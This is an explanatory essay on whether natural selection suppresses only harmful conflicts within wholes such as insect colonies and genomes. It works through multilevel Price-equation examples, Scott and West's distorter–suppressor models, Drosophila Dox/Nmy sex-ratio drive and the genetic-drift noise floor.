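# Does selection penalise only the internal conflicts that harm the whole?

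## The claim and the ideas behind it

A colony of ants, bees or wasps works in many ways like a single organism. One female, the queen, lays most of the eggs, and her daughters, the workers, feed the brood and defend the nest. Evolutionary biologists treat the colony as a whole and the workers and queen as its subunits, and they describe a body and its cells, or a genome and its genes, in the same way. The subunits of a whole cooperate, but their interests rarely coincide completely. ("Interest" is shorthand here for whatever would leave the most copies of a subunit's genes.)

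In these insects an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker that has never mated can still have sons. Queen and workers therefore compete over who produces the colony's males. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains that each caste is more closely related to its own members' sons than to the other caste's. Relatedness measures how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share a given gene through common descent. In some species the workers stop one another from breeding, which biologists call worker policing.

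The same colonies can contain another difference of interests that nobody polices. If the queen has mated with several males, her workers are a mixture of full sisters and half-sisters, and each worker would do best, genetically, by raising her own full sisters as the next queens. Workers don't do this because they cannot reliably tell the two kinds of sister apart. Bourke calls this a potential conflict, which becomes an actual conflict once it has some physical expression, such as fighting. He reserves "conflict resolution" for processes that, over evolutionary time, reduce the harm actual conflict does to the group's productivity. A colony may therefore be peaceful because its members police one another or because they lack the information to compete. Counting fights will not distinguish the two, so an observer may mistake a conflict that never started for one that is tolerated.

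### Three claims in one

The claim that selection penalises only harmful competition comes from "Coalitional Darwinism", an essay by Charles Renshaw-Whitman on his blog, Fruit of Preterition. He wrote it as a scholar in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, under the researcher Richard Ngo. His CV lists January 2026 as the start of that position, so the essay dates from the same year.

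He starts with replicators, which are things that copy themselves, spread across many separate patches and playing a prisoner's dilemma. Defectors outcompete cooperators within a patch, but patches full of cooperators outcompete patches full of defectors. Given enough incentive, a patch may evolve ways to keep out defectors from elsewhere, police those that arise inside it, and suppress internal competition generally. A patch that does all this reproduces as a unit. Selection then acts on it as a unit, and the replicators inside become subagents of a larger agent.

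Renshaw-Whitman argues that the whole then ends up "policing only those interactions which directly affect the function of the higher level organism", and that selection acts against stricter policing. He gives two reasons: chance outweighs selection when the harm is slight enough, and the remaining competition supplies variation from which the whole can later benefit. He hopes eventually to apply these ideas to circuits inside neural networks. He claims only that effects of this type "in principle can exist", and he would not be very surprised if some of his examples had other causes. He gives no measured case of lax policing outperforming strict policing, and his nearest example is the intron, a stretch of DNA that cells cut out of a gene's message before using it. On his account, introns began as parasites, and their cutting machinery was probably the ancestor of more advanced machinery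 that cells now use. That would show that a tolerated parasite turned out useful, but not that selection acted against lineages that tolerated less.

The sentence about policing contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others:

1. Selection on the whole suppresses the conflicts that harm it.
2. It leaves harmless conflicts alone.
3. It works against policing that is stricter than this.

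A seriously harmful conflict that persists for millions of years counts against the idea that selection suppresses harmful conflicts. Policing of competition that does no harm to the whole counts against the idea that selection tolerates harmless ones. If lineages with very strict policing do just as well as their laxer relatives, that counts against the idea that selection penalises strictness.

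Selection can tolerate harmless conflict without penalising wholes that police it strictly. If a conflict costs the whole nothing, wholes that stop it do no better than wholes that let it run, so selection among wholes does not favour policing it. Selection acts against policing it only if the policing has a cost, such as energy spent on enforcement, innocent subunits punished by mistake, or useful variation lost. Without such a cost, strict policing can become more or less common by chance. It can also arise as a side effect of policing a more harmful conflict, and then persist because nothing removes it. Renshaw-Whitman's argument therefore requires a cost to policing. Whether there is one is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between beehives and genomes.

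### Where the idea comes from

Much of this is older than the essay. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament of genes. Each gene acts in its own interest, but if its acts hurt the others, they combine to suppress it. A gene that spreads by damaging its carrier also damages the prospects of every other gene in that carrier. There are many of these other genes, and a mutation in any of them that silences the harmful gene may spread (later theorists modelled when it does). Leigh thus said explicitly that harmful genes are suppressed, and implied that harmless ones are tolerated. His comparison doesn't include the penalty on strictness, which is the part of the claim with the least history behind it.

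Richard Dawkins later named the puzzle that Leigh's parliament was meant to solve the "paradox of the organism". The puzzle is why bodies function so well as wholes if selection favours genes that get copied by whatever means. Part of his answer was that the genes in a body are mostly passed on by the same route, through sperm or eggs, so what helps one gene get passed on usually helps the rest.

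Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, start from the same puzzle and extend it from genomes to mating pairs and societies. They observe that conflict resolution often deals only with the manifestation of a conflict and leaves its source in place. When a genome silences one transposon (a stretch of DNA that inserts copies of itself elsewhere in the genome), many others remain, and each would still gain by copying itself. The exceptions they mention are rare, chiefly development from a single cell and the early separation of reproductive cells from the rest of the body, which change what a cell stands to gain. "Suppressed" in the first claim therefore has to mean that less actual conflict takes place, because almost nothing in biology would qualify if it meant that the subunits' interests had become the same.

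A third line of work concerns the major transitions, in which formerly independent units merged into new individuals, as when cells formed bodies or insects formed colonies. Bourke adopts David Queller's distinction between fraternal transitions, which join relatives, and egalitarian ones, which join unrelated partners. The ancestor of all complex cells arose through an egalitarian transition, when one single-celled organism engulfed another. The distinction matters here because close relatives may have little conflict to police. The first multicellular bodies were small clones, whose cells shared all their genes and so had no evolutionary conflict. In a clone, even the tension between maintaining the body and producing offspring is a trade-off rather than a conflict, because the same compromise is best for every cell's genes.

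The biologist Jacobus Boomsma concludes from this that conflict played a minimal part in the origin of such transitions. Bourke agrees about the first multicellular bodies but disagrees about insect colonies, where he finds conflict from the start, notably over who replaces the founding queen. He adds that the clones could begin without conflict only because earlier transitions had already brought transposons, cheating chromosomes and the symbionts inside cells under control. The coalitions in Renshaw-Whitman's essay generally consist of replicators that have to rely on policing because they are unrelated. His claim should therefore apply most to genomes and partnerships between species, and least to clones.

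### Selection at two levels, with numbers

The standard tool for keeping selection among wholes apart from selection within them is the multilevel form of an equation published by George Price in 1972. Michod, in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, gives it in this form:

$$\bar{W}\,\Delta\bar{q} = \mathrm{Cov}(W_s, q_s) + \mathrm{E}[W_s\,\Delta q_s]$$

Here q_s is the share of members with some trait in whole *s*, and W_s is the average number of offspring per member of that whole. The barred letters are the same quantities for the entire population, and Δ means the change over one generation. The change in the trait is the sum of selection among wholes and selection within wholes. The first term on the right, selection among wholes, is positive when wholes with more of the trait produce more offspring. The second, selection within wholes, is the average change in the trait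 inside wholes, weighted towards those that produce more offspring.

Suppose two colonies have 100 members each, and offspring resemble their parents. Some members are restrained, and others grab resources from the common store. Restraint helps everybody in the colony, including grabbers, but lowers the restrained member's own reproduction. A grabber leaves 1 + 2q_s offspring, and a restrained member of the same colony leaves 0.5 fewer.

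| | Colony A | Colony B |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained members at the start | 80 | 20 |
| Grabbers at the start | 20 | 80 |
| Offspring per restrained member | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Offspring per grabber | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Total offspring | 220 | 130 |
| Restrained share among offspring | 76.4% | 13.8% |

The restrained share falls in both colonies, from 80% to 76.4% in A and from 20% to 13.8% in B. Yet across the two colonies together it rises from 50% (100 of 200 members) to 53.1% (186 of 350 offspring). Colony A has more restrained members and produces far more offspring, enough to outweigh the losses within each colony. In the equation, selection among colonies contributes +0.135 and selection within them contributes −0.08. Dividing the sum, 0.055, by the average of 1.75 offspring per member gives the rise of 3.1 percentage points.

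The advantage is precarious because it depends on the colonies differing from each other, and grabbers gain inside both with every generation. Policing makes grabbing unprofitable, which brings the second term from −0.08 to zero while the colony keeps the benefit of restraint.

If each colony instead produces exactly 200 offspring whatever its members do, and a grabber takes twice the share of a restrained member, the competition does the colony no harm. Selection among colonies is then zero because both are equally productive, even though the grabbing is at least as fierce as before. Only selection within colonies remains, and the proportion of restrained members falls from 50% to 38.9% in one generation.

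If policing stops all grabbing in this harmless case without reducing output, the policed and unpoliced colonies each produce 200 offspring, and selection among colonies favours neither. If policing reduces output by 5%, the policed colony produces 190 and selection favours the unpoliced one. The third claim is true only with that reduction. In the harmful case, the same policing would be worthwhile, since a colony in which all 100 members behaved with restraint would produce 250 offspring, or about 238 after the 5% reduction, compared with 220 for colony A.

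A conflict that is harmless to the whole can still harm some of its members, and this counts against the second claim. In the harmless case, a restrained member of colony A leaves about 1.67 offspring while the grabbing goes on, but it would leave 1.9 under the costly police. Policing makes the colony as a whole worse off but its restrained majority better off, so pressure for policing can come from subunits within the colony that are protecting their own share.

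### How much selection makes a whole?

In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, Wilson (2024) defines Williams' Rule as the principle that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level and tends to be undermined by selection at lower levels. Biologists broadly accept this principle but disagree about how much undermining can occur before a whole's traits stop counting as adaptations of the whole. Clarke sets out the two main positions in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*.

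Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen hold that a group has adaptations of its own only when there is no selection within it, either because its members are clones or because policing has eliminated competition among them. Gardner has since relaxed this to allow "negligible" selection within the group. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson require only that selection among groups make up more than half of the total. In the example, selection has a size of 0.135 among colonies and 0.08 within them, so selection among colonies makes up about 63% of the total. Restraint therefore counts as a colony adaptation by Sober and Wilson's standard but not by Gardner and Grafen's.

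The two camps also disagree about policing. Sober and Wilson regard it as a product of selection among groups, while Gardner and Grafen hold that before policing is in place, there is no adapted group that it could be an adaptation of. Some of this disagreement is verbal, but it bears on who does the policing in the essay's claim. A whole can fine-tune its policing and drop any excess only if selection among wholes already acts on the trait. Early in a transition it may not, and any policing at that stage would reflect what the subunits gained from it.

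### Function and fitness

Renshaw-Whitman describes interactions that affect the *function* of the whole. Selection responds to fitness, the expected number of descendants or copies a unit leaves, and to function only as far as it changes fitness. Clarke illustrates this with the polar bear's white fur. The fur retains heat, so in that sense retaining heat is its function, but it evolved to do so only to the extent that warm bears passed on more genes for white fur.

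Harm to the whole's functioning and harm to its fitness usually go together, but when they don't, the claim has to be about fitness. A conflict among the cells of an animal past its last breeding season can wreck the animal's functioning without reducing its number of descendants, and selection will not suppress it. A conflict can also lower fitness without disrupting functioning. A colony whose queen and workers disagree over how many males to raise may run smoothly and still produce a mixture of males and young queens that leaves fewer descendants than another mixture would.

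If "harmful" means "harmful to fitness", though, the first claim has very little content, because it is close to true by definition that selection tends to remove what lowers fitness. We can still test how large the harm must be before selection acts on it, and whether a mutation that could stop the harm ever arises.

### What can "conflict between levels" mean?

The philosopher of biology Pierrick Bourrat has questioned whether selection at different levels can conflict at all. A colony's output of members is the sum of its members' outputs. If one measures the fitness of colonies and members in the same environment and over the same period, the two measures cannot diverge, and selection of collectives is selection of individuals described in another way. On this view, an apparent conflict between levels comes from comparing a short-run measure at one level with a longer-run measure at the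 other.

In the example, restrained members leave an average of 1.86 offspring across both colonies, and grabbers leave 1.64. Restraint is the fitter trait and it spreads, so on his view it is hard to see where the conflict lies.

Michod takes another reason for suspicion from George Williams. If a herd of deer is divided into groups at random, some groups will contain more fast runners than others. Those groups will survive better, and the first term of Price's equation will register selection among groups, although each deer would have run just as fast alone. To avoid this problem, Michod asks what fitness an individual would have if it left its group. A fast deer would lose no fitness by leaving. A cell that has become specialised for life in a body may be unable to reproduce outside it, and Michod assumes that only selection on groups can have reduced its solitary fitness so far.

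The claim is about conflict between subunits, and neither objection removes that conflict. Clarke reports a similar reply from Sober and Wilson, that averaging a trait's fitness over all groups correctly predicts whether it will spread but hides the mechanism. If one restrained member of colony A switched to grabbing, it would leave 0.48 more offspring, but the colony's total would fall by 1.5 because its 99 companions would each lose a little. This is a potential conflict in Bourke's sense, a difference between what is best for one party and what is best for the others. Describing it doesn't require assigning any fitness to the colony.

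## When a gene that suppresses a selfish gene spreads

Genomes are a good place to test the claim because biologists can work out which genes gain from a conflict and which lose. Leigh argued for a parliament of genes mostly in words, and left open how much harm a selfish gene must do before a gene that suppresses it will spread. Scott and West (2019) answered that question with a mathematical model in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. Their model is probably the closest there is to a formal version of Renshaw-Whitman's claim.

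The whole in this model is an organism, and the subunits are its genes. A distorter is a gene that gains by pushing one of its carrier's traits away from the value that would give the carrier the most descendants. The classic example is offspring sex ratio. A father passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, so a gene on it reaches more offspring if he has mostly daughters. Most of his other genes do best when he has both sons and daughters. A suppressor is a gene elsewhere in the genome that silences the distorter.

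### When each gene spreads

An animal has two versions of most genes, one from each parent, and normally passes each version to half of its offspring. A distorter paired with an ordinary version is passed to more than half. Scott and West write this share as (1 + t)/2, where the transmission bias t runs from 0 (a fair split) to 1 (every offspring). The distorter also reduces its carrier's number of offspring from 1 to 1 − c_trait. Both t and c_trait increase with the distorter's strength k, which is how much it changes the trait.

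While the distorter is rare, nearly all its carriers have a single copy, so each generation its numbers change by a factor of (1 + t)(1 − c_trait). It spreads if that factor is above 1, which is the same as

$$c_{trait} < t\,(1 - c_{trait})$$

The left side is the offspring lost to the harm, and the right side is the extra offspring that inherit the distorter because of its bias. If nothing suppresses the distorter, it keeps spreading until every animal has two copies. The bias then no longer gives it an advantage, because no ordinary version remains, but the harm continues.

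The model's suppressor acts only in animals that carry the distorter. It restores the trait and the fair split, but reduces the animal's offspring by c_sup. Once every animal carries the distorter, an animal with the suppressor has 1 − c_sup offspring and an animal without it has 1 − c_trait, so the suppressor spreads if c_sup is smaller than c_trait. Selection then turns against the distorter, because its carriers lose offspring to suppression and no longer get a transmission advantage. In every case that Scott and West calculated, the distorter disappeared. The suppressor stayed in part of the population, where it no longer reduced offspring because it had nothing left to act on.

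Scott and West illustrate this with c_sup = 0.15, t = 0.87k and c_trait = 0.9k^1.5. These values give three different outcomes.

| | k = 0.2 | k = 0.4 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission bias t | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Offspring lost to the distortion | 8% | 23% | 42% |
| Growth per generation of a rare distorter | ×1.08 | ×1.04 | ×0.89 |
| Growth per generation of a rare suppressor, once the distorter is universal | ×0.92 | ×1.10 | does not arise |
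| Outcome | Distorter spreads and stays | Distorter spreads, then a suppressor removes it | Distorter never spreads |

Suppression begins at a strength of about 0.30, and above about 0.47 a distorter is too harmful to spread at all.

The distorter that persists reduces its carriers' offspring by 8%. One that reduced them by 14% would also persist, because silencing it reduces offspring by 15%. In this model, a distorter persists if it does less harm than silencing it would, which is a weaker claim than that only harmless conflict persists.

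The third claim, that selection works against overly strict policing, also holds in the model. A suppressor of the weakest distorter in the table loses about 8% of its share each generation. That result depends entirely on the assumed cost of suppression. Without that cost, a suppressor would spread against any harmful distorter. At a cost of 1%, the distorter strength above which a suppressor spreads would drop from 0.30 to about 0.05. Scott and West expect real costs, such as energy and errors by the silencing machinery, to be low, so they expect the tolerated distortions to be minor.

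### Why distorters grow stronger

A distorter could escape suppression by staying weak, but selection among distorters usually prevents this. Suppose every animal carries a distorter of a certain strength, and a slightly stronger mutant appears. In an animal with one copy of each, the mutant goes to more than half of the offspring. It replaces the older distorter if this gain exceeds the additional harm. Repeated small steps of this kind take the strength to a target at which one more step would bring as much loss as gain:

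$$\frac{dt}{dk}\,(1 - c_{trait}) = \frac{dc_{trait}}{dk}$$

If the harm at the target exceeds the cost of suppression, the distorter crosses the suppression threshold as it evolves towards the target, and a suppressor spreads. Scott and West simulated this in a population of 2,000 animals, letting the strengths of both distorters and suppressors evolve. They set t = k, c_trait = k/2 and c_sup = 0.1, which puts the threshold at 0.2 and the target at 1. On average across 100 runs, both strengths increased at first, and then the distorters vanished.

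With the values in the table, however, the target is about 0.301, where the distorter deprives its carriers of 14.9% of their offspring, just under the 15% loss from suppression. A distorter that evolved in small steps would stop there and go on doing that harm indefinitely, although a larger mutation might overshoot the target and bring on suppression. Escalation therefore leads to suppression only if suppression does little harm compared with what the distorter evolves to do. Scott and West state this condition and think that real genomes generally meet it.

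They also assume that one suppressor silences the original distorter and all its mutants, with the same loss of fitness each time, because their DNA sequences are so similar. A mutant with a change in the sequence the suppressor recognises could escape, and a new suppressor would have to evolve.

### The average over a long history

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a suitable suppressor soon arises. Scott and West's second set of models drops this assumption. They divide the genome's γ genes into a faction that would gain from a particular distortion and a remainder that would lose. The faction makes up a share θ of the genome, and the remainder makes up 1 − θ. Each generation, a gene in the faction has a probability ρ_D of producing a new distorter, and a gene in the remainder has a probability ρ_S of producing the matching suppressor.

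A new distorter then appears every 1/(θγρ_D) generations, and its suppressor follows 1/((1 − θ)γρ_S) generations later. If we ignore the comparatively short time that each takes to spread, the trait is distorted by k until the suppressor arrives and by nothing from then until the next distorter. The average distortion is k multiplied by the fraction of time spent waiting for a suppressor:

$$\text{average distortion} = \frac{k\,\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

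Genome size and the general mutation rate cancel out, because increasing either one produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

Scott and West estimate that about 4% of genes in human females, those on the X chromosomes and those inherited through the cytoplasm of the egg, would gain from an excess of daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96, or about 0.042, times the distorter's strength, k. When k is 0.6, the average is 0.025. A distorter that strong can spread because the harm in this part of the paper is k/2. If suppressors were ten times harder to evolve than distorters, the average distortion would be ten times higher.

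A low average loss can include long periods of serious harm. With a million genes and Scott and West's illustrative rate of one in 100 billion per gene per generation, a faction with 4% of the genes produces a new distorter every 2.5 million generations, and the suppressor takes another 104,000 generations to appear. Until then, carriers of a distorter of strength 0.6 lose 30% of their offspring, although the loss over the whole cycle averages only 1.25%. Under the same assumptions, a distorter of strength 0.19 is just too weak to provoke suppression, and its carriers would lose 9.5% for as long as it stayed that weak, so tolerated conflicts can do more damage over the long run than suppressed ones.

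New distorters may also appear before the old ones have gone. Scott and West simulated this with two kinds of distorter. A simple distorter is partly silenced even by suppressors that evolved against other distorters, and it does a lot of additional harm when a stronger distorter already controls the trait. A sophisticated distorter is silenced only by its own suppressor and does less additional harm in that situation. When the faction was small, distorters rarely overlapped and the formula held. When the faction approached half the genome, overlap was common, and sophisticated distorters produced more distortion than the formula predicts, while simple ones produced less.

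Genome size and mutation rate also began to matter in these large factions, because both affect how many distorters overlap. But when Scott and West let the strengths evolve, distorters grew stronger, suppressors removed them faster, and fewer overlapped, so the average moved back towards the formula.

Models of three particular conflicts showed the same general pattern. The first involved a sex-ratio distorter on the X chromosome, and the second involved a gene for helping relatives that is active only when inherited from the mother. The third involved a bacterial gene that makes its host produce a substance useful to neighbouring cells. This gene is carried on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that can move between cells.

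### Dox and its suppressor

The best evidence from real genomes comes from sex-ratio distorters in fruit flies. In *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so males that carry it have mostly daughters. Biologists rarely see this skew because *Nmy* ("not much yang"), a suppressor on another chromosome, usually silences *Dox*. The broken version of the suppressor is written *nmy*.

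Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced the suppressor through thousands of crosses. They ended up with two lines of flies that differed, in the relevant stretch of the third chromosome, only in two pieces of DNA that one line was missing. The suppressor worked only in the line that had these pieces. Males with only the broken version had up to 93% daughters when reared at 18 °C, but about 60% at 25 °C.

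The suppressor is a rearranged copy of the distorter. At some point, an RNA transcript of *Dox* was copied back into DNA and inserted into the third chromosome, where part of it was later duplicated in reverse. RNA made from this stretch folds into a hairpin. According to *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis*, the cell cuts the hairpin into fragments about 21 letters long, which match the RNA of *Dox* and its parent gene, *MDox*, and silence both. Scott and West cite this mechanism as a reason to think that suppression harms the fly very little.

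Two further experiments support this account. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, identified *Dox* and showed that males with neither a working distorter nor a working suppressor father a normal ratio of sons to daughters. Losing the suppressor therefore skews the sex ratio only if a working distorter is present. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs* reports that knocking out *Nmy* switched *Dox* and *MDox* back on and reduced the number of sons.

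The harm *Dox* does depends on temperature and the population's sex ratio. At 18 °C, unsuppressed males produced less than half as many functional sperm as normal males. At room temperature, they had about as many offspring as normal males, but more than three quarters were daughters. This bias does not harm the rest of the genome while the population has equal numbers of males and females, because a daughter then leaves as many offspring on average as a son. As *Dox* spreads and males become scarce, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, so genes that end up mostly in daughters are at a disadvantage. This increasing harm is not included in Scott and West's general model, where harm is fixed, but harm can vary in their separate model of an X-linked distorter.

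An excess of females may help a population by letting it produce more young. Rood and Freedberg (2016), in *Intragenomic conflict produces sex ratio dynamics that favor maternal sex ratio distorters*, simulated this and found that the gain disappeared under conditions that let suppressors become universal. In most of their simulations, suppressors never became universal. Suppression in this case benefits most of an animal's genes, but it may not benefit the animal's group.

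*Dox* and *Nmy* fit the direction of Scott and West's predictions better than the details. The model predicts that either the distorter disappears or the suppressor becomes universal, but neither has happened in *D. simulans*. Tao and colleagues found flies without a working suppressor in stocks from California and Massachusetts, and some natural X chromosomes lack parts of the *Dox* family, according to the knockout study. The populations may be on their way to one of the predicted endpoints.

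The *Dox* gene family is a bigger problem for the assumption that one suppressor covers all variants. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Dox*-like genes have multiplied on the X chromosomes of *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives within roughly 250,000 years. *D. simulans* has five and each of the others has twelve. All three species have two suppressor genes, whose small RNAs appear to match different members of the family. Knocking out *Tmy*, the second suppressor in *D. simulans*, made males sterile in the strain tested. Conflict in these flies does little visible damage, but it has led to repeated rounds of new distorters and suppressors.

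### Do suppressors evolve more often against costlier elements?

The model's central prediction is that greater harm makes suppression more likely. Scott and West cite several findings from other sex-ratio distorters. Suppressors evolved in laboratory populations of two fly species that carried an X-linked distorter. Another suppressor spread from rarity through a natural population in about five generations. These findings show that suppressors evolve in response to distorters, sometimes very fast, but they don't compare mild distorters with severe ones.

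A survey of natural populations of *D. simulans*, which found that populations with more sex-ratio distortion also had more suppression, comes closer. But it compared populations of one species rather than different distorters, and a distorter may provoke more suppression in some places because it is more common there.

A proper test would rank many selfish elements by the harm they do when active and check which ones have suppressors. No such comparison seems to exist, and a fair one would be hard to make. A suppressed element is difficult to notice until a cross with another population or species separates it from its suppressor, while active elements with dramatic effects are much easier to find. A simple count would therefore probably understate how often harmful elements are suppressed.

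Two old and harmful elements, one in mice and one in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, are exceptions. Presgraves and colleagues report that extensive searches have found no established suppressor for either, and they call the reason "unclear". For the fly, Tao and colleagues suggested that the severe harm to males might be the explanation, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Scott and West's model.

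A model by Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, shows how high costs could have that effect. It concerns meiotic drivers, genes that get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm. In this model a driver harms only animals with two copies, reducing their fitness by s. If its transmission advantage is δ, and δ is smaller than s, the driver settles at a frequency of p = δ/s and never becomes universal. A more harmful driver is therefore rarer. A suppressor on another chromosome has an advantage per generation of about

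$$2p^2(1-p)\,\delta s$$

The advantage depends on how common the driver is as well as how much harm it does. With δ = 0.05, doubling the harm has these effects:

| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the driver | 50% | 25% |
| Average loss of fitness in the population | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Advantage of a cost-free suppressor | 0.125% | 0.094% |

A suppressor that reduced its carriers' fitness by 0.1% would spread against the milder driver but not against the more harmful one. Under these formulas, the advantage of suppression is greatest when s is twice δ and falls as s rises further. The driver that does twice as much harm to each affected animal also causes half the loss to the population, so which driver is "more harmful" depends on whether harm is measured per affected animal or across the population.

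Scott and West's rule works because, in their general model, an unsuppressed distorter spreads to every animal, so they all suffer its full harm. Where the harm itself keeps a selfish gene rare, extra harm may protect the gene from suppression.

### Drivers outside the model, and distorters that stay silent

Scott and West confine their conclusions to elements that gain by distorting a trait, but many drivers gain in other ways. *Segregation Distorter*, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, gets into most of a male's offspring by disabling the sperm that lack it. Any effect on the fly's fertility is a side effect that the driver would do better without. Scott and West leave such drivers out because the same value of the trait is best for both the driver and the rest of the genome. It is harder to leave them out of the claim about policing, since a side effect can still harm the whole.

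Suppressors evolve against some selfish genes. A fly can resist the driver Segregation Distorter by losing the DNA sequence that the driver targets or by having a suppressor elsewhere in its genome. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 90 strains of *D. melanogaster* from one natural population and found that suppressors were widespread.

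Suppressors of weak drivers like this may come mainly from a few genes close to the driver's position rather than from the rest of the genome. A suppressor that arises very close to that position, but on the matching chromosome without the driver, almost always stays with the harmless version of the gene, and so benefits from the better health of the animals that inherit it. One that arises close to the driver on the same chromosome stays with the harmful version and almost certainly dies out. Averaged over both cases, a suppressor very close to the driver's position is about ten times more likely to establish itself than one on another chromosome, in Veller's model with δ = 0.05. Genes on other chromosomes are more numerous, but if chromosomes exchanged no DNA, these genes would supply most suppressors only in species with more than 11 equal-sized chromosomes. Any harm the suppressor itself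 does makes it even more likely that the successful suppressors will be those near the driver.

This doesn't apply to *Dox*, because a suppressor on the X chromosome would prevent its own preferential transmission. Suppression of *Dox* has to come from the rest of the genome, as Leigh imagined.

Suppression can also leave the distorter in place. In Scott and West's main model, the suppressor acts only when the distorter is present, so carrying the distorter still lowers fitness and selection removes it. A suppressor that is always active reduces its carriers' fitness equally whether or not they have the distorter. Once every individual carries such a suppressor, the distorter no longer affects fitness and can stay in the population without any visible effect.

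A silent distorter can become active again if mating separates it from its suppressor. Crosses between fly species have exposed hidden distorters this way, and *Gene flow mediates the role of sex chromosome meiotic drive* presents evidence that the stretch of X chromosome containing *Dox* and *MDox* recently moved between *D. simulans* and its relative *Drosophila mauritiana*. Presgraves and colleagues add that mutations will eventually destroy a silenced distorter unless it changes in a way that lets it drive again.

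### A parliament without a majority

Scott and West define the "individual" as the majority interest within the genome, so a faction can never make up more than half the genome. Haig (2014), in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise*, questions whether there is always a majority. He disputes Grafen's view that an individual's interests are those of the largest set of genes that share the same pattern of inheritance. Haig argues that in some interactions between relatives no set of genes predominates. He attributes this to recombination, which reshuffles the parents' chromosomes in every generation, and genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from.

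To illustrate imprinting, suppose an animal can help a half-sibling that has the same mother but a different, unrelated father. A gene that the animal got from its mother has an even chance of being in the half-sibling too, so copies of that gene increase if the half-sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. A gene from the father has no such chance, so its copies decrease if helping reduces the helper's offspring at all. Each parent contributes about half of the genome.

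In Scott and West's model of a maternally active gene for helping, strong distortions were suppressed, as usual. This requires most of the genome to oppose the distortion. Most genes are not imprinted, meaning that their activity is the same whichever parent they came from, and in this example such a gene would gain only if the help were worth more than four times what the helper loses by giving it. If unimprinted genes control the outcome, they form a majority that favours a compromise, but if the imprinted genes on the two sides control it, there may be no majority.

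If mutation rates are equal, the formula gives an average distortion of 0.042k for a faction with 4% of the genome, 0.67k for one with 40%, and k for one with exactly half, as if suppression didn't exist. The model therefore strongly supports Leigh's argument in cases like sex-ratio distortion, where the faction is small, but supports it much less in the cases Haig has in mind.

Haig instead proposes thinking of the organism as an "arbiter among competing interests within a collective". On this view, an organism can be well adapted even if none of its traits is the best possible for a single set of genes. That makes the word "harmful" harder to apply. In the half-sibling example, a moderate amount of helping is too little for the genes from the mother and too much for the genes from the father. Neither set is a majority, so the genome provides no neutral standard for deciding which one is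 doing harm.

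## Harm too small, too late or too well hidden for selection to act on

In Scott and West's model, a distorter that reduces its carriers' offspring by 8% persists because silencing it would reduce them by 15%. Harm can also persist when stopping it would not reduce offspring at all. The harm may be so slight that chance outweighs selection, it may not affect the whole until most of the subunits are defective, or it may come after the whole has finished reproducing.

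### The noise floor

The number of offspring an animal leaves depends partly on luck, and the effect of luck on a population depends on the population's size. Renshaw-Whitman models each generation as a random draw of N_e individuals. N_e, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random change as the real one.

Suppose a share p of the population carries a variant that changes fitness by a proportion s. Selection moves p by about s·p(1 − p) per generation, and chance moves it up or down by about √(p(1 − p)/N_e), where N_e is the effective population size. With N_e = 10,000 and p = 0.5, chance typically shifts the share by half a percentage point. If s is 0.0001, selection shifts it by only 0.0025 percentage points, 1/200 as much.

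Selection pushes in the same direction every generation, though, while random shifts partly cancel out. Over t generations the effect of selection grows in proportion to t, and the effect of chance only in proportion to √t. But selection has limited time, because after roughly N_e generations chance alone will usually have eliminated one of the variants. Setting t = N_e gives s·N_e·p(1 − p) for selection and √(p(1 − p)) for chance. Leaving aside the factors of p, selection has the larger effect when

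$$|s|\,N_e \geq 1$$

The noise floor is therefore a fitness difference of about 1/N_e. It isn't a sharp cut-off. By a standard formula of the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a harmful mutation with |s|N_e = 0.1 is about 90% as likely to spread to the whole population as one with no effect. At |s|N_e = 1 it is 31% as likely, and at 5 it is less than 0.1% as likely. Biologists call the random change genetic drift. (Renshaw-Whitman's essay uses "drift" for the opposite case, in which fitness differences dominate.)

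N_e is usually far below the number of animals alive. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, estimated it for 120 species from their genetic diversity and mutation rates. The median was 61,000 for mammals and 16 million for protists, which are mostly single-celled. A conflict that reduced its carriers' offspring by one in 100,000 would therefore be too small for selection to act on in a typical mammal, but far above the minimum in a typical protist. For humans they cite an N_e of about 20,000, despite a population of billions. Across species, a tenfold increase in the number of individuals went with an N_e only 1.23 times as large, so selection can act on only slightly smaller harms in more abundant species.

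### How large a gain can go unpunished?

Renshaw-Whitman turns the noise floor into a condition for a defection to evolve and persist. If s is the subunit's gain and d is the harm to the whole per unit of gain, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{N_{sub}} \leq s \leq \frac{1}{d\,N_{whole}}$$

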